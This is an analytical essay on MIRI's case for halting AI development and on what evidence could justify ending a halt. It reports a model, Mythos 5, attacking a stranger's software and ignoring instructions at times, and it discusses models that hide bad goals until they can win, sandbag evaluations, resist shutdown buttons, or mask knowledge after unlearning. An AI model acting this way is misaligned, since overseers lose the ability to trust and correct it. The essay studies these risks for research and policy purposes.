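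### Why MIRI sets the bar so high

*The Problem* divides alignment into outer alignment, which means finding a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue, and inner alignment, which means getting a particular goal into the system at all. MIRI thinks developers are still stuck on inner alignment. They can measure what a model does and train it to do something else, but have no method for putting a chosen property inside it or checking that the property is there.

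MIRI compares an AI trained to behave well to a tame tiger. Training may stop the tiger from eating its keeper, but it does not make the tiger care whether the keeper lives. The tiger has learned that certain behaviour has certain consequences, and hunger may override that lesson. In MIRI's view, a halt that ended when AIs behaved well would therefore end too early.

MIRI expects that learning to do better could take "multiple generations of researchers". Barnett and Scher say it could take years, decades or centuries, and write that the field lacks "even a theoretical roadmap" for solving the known problems with confidence. There may be other problems that nobody has noticed.

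Another of MIRI's reasons concerns people more than AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think that when today's researchers believe they have solved alignment, their belief will not be good evidence that they have. They give the example of alchemists who felt sure they knew how to turn lead into gold. In principle, that should feel different from actually knowing how, as a physicist does, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference.

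Alchemists could never have turned lead into gold by heating, dissolving and mixing, which rearrange only the electrons around an atom's nucleus. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so the change requires removing three protons. A modern physicist can explain both what would work and why everything the alchemists tried had to fail. The alchemists had a theory, a technical vocabulary and centuries of practice, but they didn't learn from any of this that they were working on the wrong part of the atom.

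Alchemists could at least have an assayer test whether their metal was gold, yet many carried on regardless of the results. Scientists, too, have often clung to a favourite theory until the evidence forced them to give it up. Yudkowsky and Soares note that this usually does little harm, because the world survives one person's mistake.

But alchemy is also an encouraging example. People no cleverer than the alchemists turned their craft into chemistry, mostly by measuring carefully and publishing the results so that others could repeat them. The example is therefore good support for demanding strong evidence before anyone builds a superintelligence, but much weaker support for MIRI's further claim that researchers will probably have to become smarter first.

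### What a mature science can do

Outsiders can recognise a mature science partly by its predictions. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of an unknown planet. An observatory in Berlin found Neptune on the first night it looked, within one degree of his predicted position.

AI developers can make some predictions like this. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted how well GPT-4 would score on its training objective, which is predicting text, using models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computation. Alignment researchers have no comparable formula for predicting what a model will want, or what it will do when it has a chance to break the rules. When Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, investigators worked backwards from the attack to a hypothesis about its cause.

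A method that has made one good prediction can still fail on the next. In 1859 Le Verrier noticed that Mercury's orbit was also slightly off and used the same kind of reasoning to infer a planet even closer to the Sun. He had good reason to trust this method, because it had already found one planet. Astronomers searched for the new planet for decades, and several reported seeing it, but it does not exist. Newton's theory of gravity is slightly wrong so near the Sun, which physicists understood only after general relativity replaced it in 1915.

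Mature sciences also produce designs that work the first time. The uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima had never had a full test. Its designers trusted it because they had measured how neutrons multiply in uranium, and the same physics would govern the bomb. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a theory of alignment can have only one real test, with an AI that could take over, and that there is therefore very little prospect of the theory working. The bomb is a problem for this argument because its designers also had only one real test, but their smaller experiments had already tested the theory they were relying on.

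A later bomb test is a better argument for MIRI. In March 1954 American physicists exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but neutrons from the explosion broke it apart and produced more fuel. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists were some of the best in the world, with nearly nine years of successful tests behind them, and they had misjudged a single reaction they could have measured in a laboratory.

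The hard question about any future theory of alignment is whether the same laws would govern weak AIs and an AI able to defeat humanity. If so, researchers could test most of the theory safely on weak AIs. MIRI suspects that new problems will appear once an AI has a real opportunity to take over.

OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that its alignment techniques relied on people's ability to supervise AI and would fail for systems much smarter than people. Nobody has yet established what would work for such systems. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, is more hopeful than MIRI and thinks the AI companies' plans might succeed. But he thinks there is no compelling evidence that they will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman, according to the summary of his June 2026 interview in Reed (2026).

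### Carlsmith's lower standard

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks for less in his essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He counts the problem as solved if people build superintelligent agents, avoid losing control to AIs, and can safely get the main benefits of those agents. Losing control means that AIs become the dominant actors on the planet by seeking power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended. An AI with strange motives would meet this standard if it did its work and did not try to seize power.

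Carlsmith considers five stricter standards and sets them all aside. One is "complete alignment", an AI that fully shares the values people would hold after unlimited reflection. Another would require methods that work for the most powerful AI possible, and a third would require methods that let a careful developer keep pace with a reckless one. The last two would require safety to last for ever or just for the first few decades.

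He sees no need to solve every later problem in advance. The first superintelligence would only have to be good enough to help people build the next one safely, or to warn them that they could not.

The usual argument for complete alignment is that nobody could restrain a superintelligence or correct its goals once it was running, so a small error in those goals would grow into a disaster. Carlsmith doubts several steps of this argument. People might limit what the AI could do and keep the ability to switch it off. Its motives might also include firm rules, such as not lying, as well as long-term aims.

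MIRI thinks these restraints would fail or make the AI worthless. In *The Problem*, it argues that nobody could safely use a superintelligence with the wrong goals to do any complicated task in the real world. Its developers could bury it underground with no network connection, but then it would be useless.

Today's models offer some evidence on how reliably AI follows rules. In the replays of the July incident, an explicit instruction not to attack stopped Mythos 5 about 88 per cent of the time. That reliability is a great help with a weak model that its operators can stop, but it would be far from enough for a superintelligence if a single failure could not be undone.

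Yudkowsky, like Carlsmith, does not insist that an AI have perfect motives, so MIRI is closer to Carlsmith in this respect than it looks. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept an AI that could do one crucial task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people, but he complained that nobody knew how to achieve even that.

Carlsmith's standard also differs in describing an outcome, so a developer who built a superintelligence carelessly and got lucky would meet it. Governments would have to decide whether to end a halt before they knew the outcome. If they adopted his standard as their exit condition, researchers would have to achieve less, but governments would still need good reasons to believe that the first superintelligence would stay under control.

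A variation on Bostrom's model shows how much each of these matters. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe starts at $p_0$, that research reduces it at a steady yearly rate $r$, and that governments lift the halt once it reaches $q$. The halt then lasts

$$t = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0}{q}\ \text{years}.$$

| Risk at the start | Risk at which the halt ends | Years if risk falls by 10% a year | Years if risk falls by 2% a year |
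|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 46 | 228 |
| 50% | 1% | 39 | 196 |
| 50% | 10% | 16 | 80 |

At the faster rate of research, Carlsmith's easier target would save only six or seven years if it lowered the starting risk from 95 per cent to 50. Accepting a final risk of 10 per cent instead of 1 would save 23 years, but a 10 per cent risk is what many people want a halt to prevent. The speed of research makes the largest difference. If researchers can make progress much faster on controlling a roughly aligned AI than on understanding and building a fully aligned one, Carlsmith's standard could shorten a halt from two centuries to four decades.

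Some people who want to slow down expect it to take less time than that. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a plan in which the United States and China would agree on a verified slowdown and companies in several countries would move slowly towards superintelligence. Larsen, speaking for the plan, suggested "maybe a decade or so". In the model above, cutting a 50 per cent risk to 10 per cent in ten years would require research to remove about 15 per cent of the remaining risk every year. That rate is optimistic but not absurd. The plan has the advantage of letting researchers study stronger systems as they go, though they would also be getting closer to the danger.

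A halt on Carlsmith's terms would probably end for some developers before others. He accepts that solving the problem in his sense is not enough while developers are racing, because a less careful rival could still lose control of its AI. Governments could let a single monitored project go ahead once it met his standard and keep the ban on everyone else.

Anyone who adopted Carlsmith's definitions as the standard would also have to keep some of MIRI's other conditions, because the definitions don't cover misuse. If a doomsday cult built an AI to destroy the world and it did as the cult intended, it would not have gone rogue under these definitions. A dictator could use a superintelligence for terrible purposes and the alignment problem would still count as solved. Carlsmith treats misuse as a separate problem. He also asks whether controlling AIs would be a serious wrong if their interests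 turned out to matter, which MIRI's lists leave out.

Part of Carlsmith's argument could justify a longer halt. He thinks people might get the main benefits of superintelligence without building superintelligent agents, by using narrower AIs, AIs that do not act on their own, or enhanced human minds. The draft agreement would already allow exceptions for medical AI. If such systems cured most of the diseases that a superintelligence could cure, far fewer people would die because of the delay, and governments could more easily justify insisting on the book's stricter standard.

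Carlsmith calls safety without the benefits of superintelligence "costly non-failure" and would accept it if necessary. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter who defended MIRI's case went further and was content for a principled solution never to arrive. The commenter noted that most people at MIRI disagree. They would consider a permanent halt a tragedy, so they need a condition for ending it that people could meet.

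## Whether anyone could tell that the condition was met

A condition for ending the halt is useful only if someone can tell when it has been met. In its texts, MIRI asks for knowledge, justified confidence and expert agreement, but governments could have apparent evidence of all three and still be wrong. In each of the four imagined cases below, a careful government might mistakenly believe that it could safely lift the halt.

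### Ten years of good behaviour

Suppose the halt has held for ten years. Researchers have trained hundreds of AIs within the treaty's limits, all less capable than people, and none has deceived a user or tried to evade its rules.

Scher and colleagues would count a years-long record of success in favour of lifting the halt, because it is one of the conditions they suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares would not. In a passage of their online supplement that Kraus quotes, they write that an AI weak enough to test safely "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Only weaker systems can provide the record the treaty calls for, and the one-try claim implies that success on them may not carry over to more powerful ones. Scher and colleagues also want a consensus among experts that the methods would work on a superintelligence, but the experts would need to base it on something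 besides the record.

A small calculation shows what the record is worth. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new kind of AI has good goals, a 40 per cent chance that it has bad goals and hides them poorly, and a 10 per cent chance that it has bad goals and will behave well until it can win. Ten clean years rule out the poor hiders. The chance that the goals are good rises to

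$$\frac{50}{50 + 10} \approx 83\%$$

and stays there, because a good hider would pass every later test too. For a more capable AI, the engineer might put the poor hiders at 10 per cent and the good ones at 40. The same ten years then raise the chance of good goals only from 50 to 56 per cent.

Critics answer that nobody has to jump from weak systems to a superintelligence. Mechanize compares AI with genetic engineering that makes people slightly cleverer in each generation. This would eventually produce people who could easily defeat everyone else, but there would be many chances along the way to notice and correct problems. S.K. replies that enhanced humans would be easier to align because they would keep most human instincts. The comparison is still useful because it suggests that the record should consist of many small steps up in ability, each testing whether the old methods still work.

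A halt might not allow enough steps. If a method has worked at each of $n$ steps, the highest failure rate per step that fits this record at the usual 95 per cent standard is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After five successes, the method could still fail at 45 per cent of steps, and after thirty, at about 10 per cent. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from MIRI's governance team, raises the same difficulty about forecasting what new models will be able to do. Evaluators could earn trust with a good record of forecasts, but no such record existed, and there may not be many generations of AI in which to build one before a dangerous model arrives. A monitored project could deliberately take thirty small steps, but the step at which an AI could first win would still differ from all the others.

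A record of finding hidden aims would be better evidence than a record of good behaviour. One team could train a secret aim into an AI and challenge another team to find it. Because the first team knows the right answer, the score measures how well the auditors' method works, whereas a record of good behaviour may show only how the AI acts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes related work from Anthropic's fellowship programme on models that researchers had given bad habits through extra training. Shone and Dunlap compared each artificial neuron with its counterpart in the original model and used the differences to find the habits. The method requires an original to compare with, and nobody would have a known safe version of a superintelligence. Aims that people plant may also be easier to find than aims that arise by themselves.

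Correct predictions would also count as evidence, if researchers could use a theory to forecast, before training, what a much larger model would want and where it would misbehave. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called predicting a new model's abilities "a fun guessing game". Dozens of correct and surprising forecasts about models' motives would be good evidence that researchers understood what produced those motives. They would not prove that the theory held for an AI capable of defeating humanity, but they would support it far better than ten years without an incident.

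### Reading most of the network

Suppose that researchers can explain most of what a network computes. This looked far off until October 2026. Most specialists in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so nobody could read the neurons directly. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire had helped establish that view. A well-known piece of evidence for it was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that both have.

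In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in Alibaba's model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron's signal can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a pole. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models. He also thinks many neurons look muddled only because they developed in stages. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". He calls his account a working hypothesis.

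Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result by examining both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron activated for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found that neurons describe a model's computation as compactly as the artificial features that researchers train separate networks to extract.

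These results are an advance, but they mostly concern the parts of a network and not what the parts do together. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, puts the share of top models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01 per cent. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes it too. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because someone can understand each part of a network and still be unable to predict what the whole network will do.

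The problem is worse in larger models. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so the 2 to 4 per cent of poles without an explanation number between 65,000 and 130,000. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical follow-up, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only about the strongest 8 per cent of one model's neurons for each piece of text, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

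Average error also reveals little about rare behaviour. A model that betrays its users once in a million tasks has almost the same average error as one that never does, so the neurons researchers leave out could include the ones that matter most. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that interpretability research began partly as a way to anticipate problems in powerful models that nobody has built yet. Outsiders also can't tell whether the new methods work on companies' private models.

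MIRI's texts imply that even full success here would not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares say that seeing a problem is different from fixing it, and they want AIs that engineers build rather than grow. A critic who prefers Carlsmith's lower standard could answer that detection is enough if governments reject every AI that shows signs of plotting. That would work if the tools missed nothing, but repeated rejection would select for any kind of plotting they did miss.

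Examining a network's internals can still reveal things that behavioural tests miss. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap studied "unlearning", extra training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a government that only asked such a model questions might have passed it.

Company researchers have turned away from trying to understand models fully. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team has also moved towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems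 without writing out its reasoning, so supervisors learn less from reading what it writes. This shift favours a halt, because teams with a new model to check every few months reasonably put off work that might take twenty years.

### A proof that the network meets its specification

Suppose next that engineers produce a computer-checked mathematical proof that a network will always meet a written specification. This would be better evidence than any number of tests, because it would cover every input, including ones no tester thought of. In the terms of *The Problem*, it would settle whether the chosen goal is in the system, but not whether that goal is safe.

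A system can have a correct security proof and still be open to attack, as happened with Wi-Fi. In 2005, researchers proved that the messages a device exchanges to join a protected network were secure. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it had already used, and could then decrypt some of its traffic. The proof was still valid, because it established that the key would stay secret and the attacker never learned it. Nobody had thought to include reinstallation in the specification.

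Specifications for an AI's goals are much harder to write, even when the goal sounds simple. Suppose people want an AI that lets them switch it off, and they give it 10 points for finishing its task and none for shutting down when someone presses an off button. If the chance of a press is $p$, the AI can expect to gain $10p$ points by disabling the button. If shutting down earns 20 points, it does best by pressing the button itself. If both earn 10, it has no reason to interfere with the button, but also no reason to keep it working or to put one on any new system it builds. An engineer could prove that a network maximises any one of these scores, and the network would still be unsafe.

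MIRI's paper *Corrigibility* analysed more careful formulas, but none met all of the paper's requirements. S.K. says more generally that nobody knows of a goal that a powerful AI could pursue exactly without disaster.

The best reply to doubts about whether anyone could tell is to prove narrower properties. Engineers could specify that a program written by an AI never sends data outside a certain machine, and experts could read that specification and agree on what it means. Governments could then allow narrow uses that come with proofs while still banning general systems. This approach doesn't work when a requirement concerns the world outside the computer. For example, "never help anyone build a weapon" has no definition in terms of a network's numerical inputs and outputs.

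### A consensus that turns out to be wrong

Nearly every expert could agree that a method will work on a superintelligence and be mistaken. Bourgon's Senate statement made consensus the only condition, so governments following it would go ahead. *The Problem* requires consensus "at minimum", so governments could ask for more, but it gives them no way to discover the mistake.

Another claim by Yudkowsky and Soares is hard to reconcile with either text. Kraus quotes them as saying that "humans simply can't tell" which proposed solutions to alignment are right, a claim he calls rather bold. If they are correct, agreement among today's experts would be nearly worthless as evidence. MIRI could still defend the requirement as a safeguard against a single overconfident company, since a method that most experts reject should not go ahead. But expert agreement would then not be enough to justify granting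 permission.

A consensus is weaker evidence if the experts could all be wrong for the same reason. If 100 experts each had a 70 per cent chance of judging a method correctly, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of a wrong majority would be less than one in ten thousand. If they all relied on one assumption that had a 20 per cent chance of being false, the chance of a wrong majority would be at least about 20 per cent, and adding a thousand more experts who relied on the same assumption would not reduce it.

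A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update compared alignment researchers to the physicists searching for the ether, and worried that MIRI, too, was overly sure of its assumptions. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity, the commenter wrote, but never took the last step, even after Einstein published it. The commenter added that from outside, such progress often looks like one person "doing some weird thing over there" until everyone suddenly understands. Consensus can also come too late, which would prolong a halt after somebody had found the answer.

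Governments could reduce both errors by paying rival teams to break each proposed method and by seeking agreement from researchers who start from different assumptions. MIRI's researchers would be an obvious choice for one team. Giving them a veto would be riskier, because a group that doubts anyone can recognise a solution might never approve one.

### Who would decide

MIRI conceded in a footnote to its 2024 update that regulators "may have a difficult time" determining when it is safe to go ahead. The footnote mentions Soares's proposal to work on human enhancement or brain emulation instead, partly because officials could recognise success there more easily.

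Officials would probably turn first to evaluations, the tests that companies and government institutes run on new models. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that these tests can prove that an AI has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. In one set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the examples of a common type of software flaw, and the testers had no way to know how much they were missing. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them after several.

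The problem is smaller for misuse, because evaluators only have to find whatever a criminal could find. As long as nobody steals the weights, evaluators can have advantages that criminals lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. An AI acting for itself might use abilities that no tester thought to look for, or fail tests on purpose. Extra training can make a model show an ability if people can supply examples of it, but nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has invented. Barnett and Thiergart add that setting traps for an AI can catch bad behaviour but can never give robust evidence of good goals. Evaluations are therefore much better at showing that governments should stop development than at showing that they may resume it.

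*Declare and Justify* proposes that developers who rely on evaluations should have to publish every assumption behind them, for example that testers had considered all the ways an AI could do harm. Independent experts would then judge whether each assumption held "with very high probability", and development would stop if any did not. Barnett and Thiergart designed this procedure for ordinary regulation, but it would suit the end of a halt because uncertainty would count against going ahead. They think nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions for AIs that act on their own, so the procedure would not end a halt today.

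The Executive Council would make the final decision, and the United States and China would both have to agree. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Requiring both governments to agree also guards against a mistake by one of them. Suppose a method is unsafe and each government has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. If they judge independently, both will approve it only 4 per cent of the time. But if they rely on the same scientists and published tests, both could approve it close to 20 per cent of the time.

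The vetoes could also block a safe method. If each government had a 30 per cent chance of refusing one, through caution or self-interest, the Council would block it 51 per cent of the time. Self-interest is likely to matter, because a government whose scientists lagged behind in the permitted research would have a reason to find the evidence insufficient, and its rival could not easily show that the doubts were insincere. If both governments wanted the economic benefits badly enough, they could also approve a method on weak evidence, and no other country could stop them.

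### Whether evidence could change either side's mind

Mechanize goes further and argues that no evidence could count against MIRI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the company's essay on the book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accept that nobody should have to build an unfriendly superintelligence to prove the point. (Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is not the Peter Barnett who works at MIRI.) But they say that a theory that makes testable predictions only about future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". Mechanize argues that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models or predict that models this capable would be easy to make friendly. When the models arrived, the pair said that their theory had been compatible with them all along.

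Yudkowsky and Soares answer with their point about friendly chatbots, and call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Yudkowsky made a more general reply in a 2024 parable about a Ponzi scheme. Its spokesman tells investors to ignore theory and look at the record, since everyone has been paid so far. An honest fund would have the same record, so the payments don't show which kind of fund it is. This is a good answer to anyone who treats friendly chatbots as proof of safety. But MIRI can't use evidence that fits both its own theory and its critics' to support its case either.

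The charge that MIRI's case cannot be tested is fair against its prediction of extinction, which nobody could test and survive, but much weaker against the premises behind it. MIRI says that developers cannot put a chosen property into a model or check that it is there. A company could refute this by doing so repeatedly and letting outsiders confirm it. The attack by Mythos 5 in July 2026 was a test of this kind, and the result supported MIRI's claim. Mechanize can reply that it had already listed cheating to earn rewards as a plausible risk.

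In the discussion of MIRI's 2024 update, one commenter worried that MIRI would lose its credibility if the next few years brought apparent progress in alignment, whether real or fake, because most people could not tell the difference. Another answered that if MIRI proved wrong about how hard alignment is, people should trust it less on other subjects and listen more to whoever had been right. Someone replying from MIRI's side agreed, and added that Soares would be less surprised by a breakthrough than Yudkowsky would. Mechanize asks for specific evidence that AIs have murderous plans, beyond the kinds of bad behaviour that humans also show.

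Interpretability could eventually provide evidence that both sides would have to take seriously. If Mechanize is right, a well-behaved model's internal workings should match its behaviour, even as models become more capable, whereas if MIRI is right, the two should diverge, especially in models that can recognise a test. Researchers could begin looking for this divergence in today's models, although tools that can read individual neurons cannot yet identify a model's plans.

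## Why MIRI wants smarter humans to do the work

If today's experts cannot tell a real solution to alignment from one that merely convinces them, governments could look for better tests or better experts. Yudkowsky and Soares put more hope in better experts. They want biotechnology to produce researchers more capable than anyone who has ever lived, who would then solve alignment during a halt.

MIRI came to this idea late. A commenter on MIRI's January 2024 strategy update recalled arguing for human enhancement as early as 2011, when MIRI still thought it could quickly solve both AI and alignment on its own. The commenter considered MIRI overconfident then and suspects it is overconfident again, this time about how hard alignment is.

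Yudkowsky summarized his current view in an online exchange, after someone described him as believing that theorists could solve alignment on paper. He expected neither theory nor experiments on weak AIs to be enough, and his message to humanity was "back off and augment". When someone asked how augmented people would solve the problem, he answered that they could do it however they liked, once they no longer expected things to work that sometimes don't. He withheld his own guesses, saying that a group that still needed his hints "should wait and augment harder".

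In a footnote to the 2024 update, MIRI reported that Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability. The footnote's example of human enhancement was uploading, which means running a detailed computer model of a person's brain. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the two mainly discuss biotechnology as the means of enhancement.

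### The argument

Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment is solvable but that present researchers are nowhere near solving it. A problem can be too hard for the best living scientists to solve at all, or to solve in time.

MIRI thinks today's researchers, like the alchemists, lack the ability to tell a real solution from one that merely feels right. If there is only one try at aligning superintelligence, as MIRI claims, researchers won't be able to make up for this by learning from failed experiments.

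Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as their example of a better way to learn. Clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks at ground level, mostly because gravity is weaker at that height. Engineers who saw this would eventually have realised that something was wrong with Newton's physics. Einstein finished general relativity in 1915, more than forty years before the first satellite, by thinking hard about much fainter evidence, such as the small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that had misled Le Verrier. They admit that this kind of genius is rare even among the best scientists.

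They hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped invent game theory and the modern computer, would have it reliably. Such people might notice when they were rationalising or looking only for evidence that supported their views, and correct for it. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but would not be systematically overconfident about unfamiliar problems.

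Augmented researchers would also still be human. Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" because the smartest people have roughly the same brains, emotions and basic goodwill as everyone else. AI systems asked to do the same research would not start with that advantage. The researchers would need only enough ability to work out how to build a stable, aligned superintelligence, without becoming superintelligent themselves. This would take a large number of them years or decades, which the halt would provide.

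Yudkowsky and Soares call the whole plan very uncertain. They consider augmentation the most promising of several routes that don't depend on AI, and want governments to explore others too. They also say augmentation is no use during a race to build superintelligence, because even if medicine could already produce augmented people, those people probably couldn't align a superintelligence within six years while companies hurried to build an unaligned one.

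People who dislike augmentation can still support a halt, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer to postpone the argument over augmentation until the danger has passed, which is sensible politics. In the online exchange, one reader thought "back off" was a far better message by itself, because adding "augment" made it sound like the opening of a science-fiction apocalypse. But a supporter who rejects augmentation needs another way to end the halt, since Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe that monitoring can last forever.

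### Whether intelligence brings good judgement

The link between intelligence and knowing when one is right carries most of the argument. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of proposed alignment methods would work. A researcher accepts a good method with probability $a$ and a bad one with probability $b$. The chance that an accepted method works is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)\,b}.$$

If one method in a hundred would work, and a researcher accepts 90 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones, an accepted method has only a 15 per cent chance of working. To raise that to 90 per cent, the researcher could accept no more than about one bad method in a thousand, which is fifty times fewer than before.

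Intelligence does help people judge probabilities. The economist Chris Dawson took survey data in which people over 50 in England estimated their own chances of living to particular ages, and compared their answers with official life tables. The lowest-scoring 2.5 per cent on cognitive tests (roughly, IQs below 70) made errors more than twice as large as those of the top 2.5 per cent (roughly, IQs above 130), according to the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025). Genetic variants linked to intelligence were also associated with better estimates, which suggests that intelligence is part of the cause. A twofold difference across that range is modest compared with a fiftyfold one, though the two figures measure different kinds of error.

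Forecasting tournaments also link cognitive ability to better predictions, but much depends on other things. The Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers to predict world events for American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that people with better reasoning and number skills forecast more accurately, as did people who were more open to changing their minds. Short online training cut errors by 6 to 11 per cent a year, and teams of about 10 to 15 beat people working alone in all four years.

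Feedback may matter as much as talent. When weather forecasters give a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* links this unusually good calibration to how often they find out whether they were right. Alignment researchers would get no such feedback about superintelligence.

Even the best forecasters have done badly on AI. In a 2022 tournament of 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records, the superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent to an outcome that occurred in July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Across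 the 38 questions with known answers, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risks. A good record on short-term questions would therefore be little help to governments in deciding whose judgement to trust on superintelligence.

The evidence that should worry MIRI most is about myside bias, the failing it hopes to cure. This is the habit of finding and reading evidence in a way that favours one's own convictions. In decades of studying reasoning errors, Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak found almost every bias they tested to be weaker in more intelligent people, with myside bias the one exception. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) describes it as independent of intelligence and education. It is also no weaker in people who score highly on a questionnaire about willingness to consider opposing evidence. Two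 further studies in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* found no reliable link between myside bias and any of 15 personal characteristics, including how carefully people think.

Intelligent people are no better at seeing their own biases, either. The "bias blind spot" is the belief that other people are biased but you are not. A 2012 paper by West, Meserve and Stanovich found it slightly larger in people who scored higher on tests of thinking. According to *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a magazine turned this into a claim that smart people are more biased in general, which the paper did not support.

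Stanovich and Toplak separate testable beliefs, which observation can settle, from distal ones, which it can't. People show myside bias about distal beliefs they care about. Nobody can test the belief "my method would control a superintelligence" until somebody builds one, so for now it behaves like a distal belief, even though it looks testable. A researcher who has spent fifteen years on the method also cares about it a great deal. Extra intelligence may therefore help least with the judgement that MIRI most wants to improve.

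None of these studies included anyone smarter than Einstein, so they cannot refute MIRI's claim, since something might change far above the normal range. But the claim then rests on a few examples of genius rather than on measurements, and Einstein is a mixed example. In 1911 he predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by about half the true amount. German astronomers travelled to Crimea to measure the bending during a 1914 eclipse, but war broke out and the Russians interned them. Einstein had corrected his prediction by the time astronomers succeeded in measuring the bending in 1919. Between the two predictions, he published a faulty version of his equations and defended it for more than two years, although it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. He found his own mistakes, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares admire, but he needed time and a known fact to check his work against. They could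 fairly reply that this is why they want people smarter than Einstein.

Myside bias also suggests a simpler remedy. People are biased toward their own convictions, so three reviewers with no stake in a method could judge it instead. If each were as fallible as the researcher above and their errors were independent, all three would accept only one bad method in 8,000, and a method they all accepted would have a 98 per cent chance of working. Requiring all three to agree would also reject about 27 per cent of good methods. Independence would be hard to achieve, though. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that ordinary humans share too many weaknesses for any number of reviewers to be enough, and they may be right about a subject as strange as superintelligence.

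### Who else would get smarter

Not all of the smarter people would work on alignment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification and blogs as tsvibt, has written two essays on whether his work makes an AI disaster more or less likely. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he gives his reasons for thinking it helps, listing deference to Yudkowsky first. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* he collects every reason he can find for thinking it hurts. He doesn't believe many of them, but says that some give him pause.

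The second essay assumes that enhancement would be open to anyone who wanted it, because Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting it to morally good people would be impractical and very hard to justify.

He divides the research that makes AI more capable into two kinds. "Red" research scales up methods that already work, and it needs data centres and a lot of money. "Blue" research looks for new ideas, which a few people can do with ordinary computers. Blue research is short of hard ideas, so brilliant people would speed it up more than Red research. Inspectors can find Red research much more easily. A halt would shut down most Red research, but Blue research would steadily weaken the halt.

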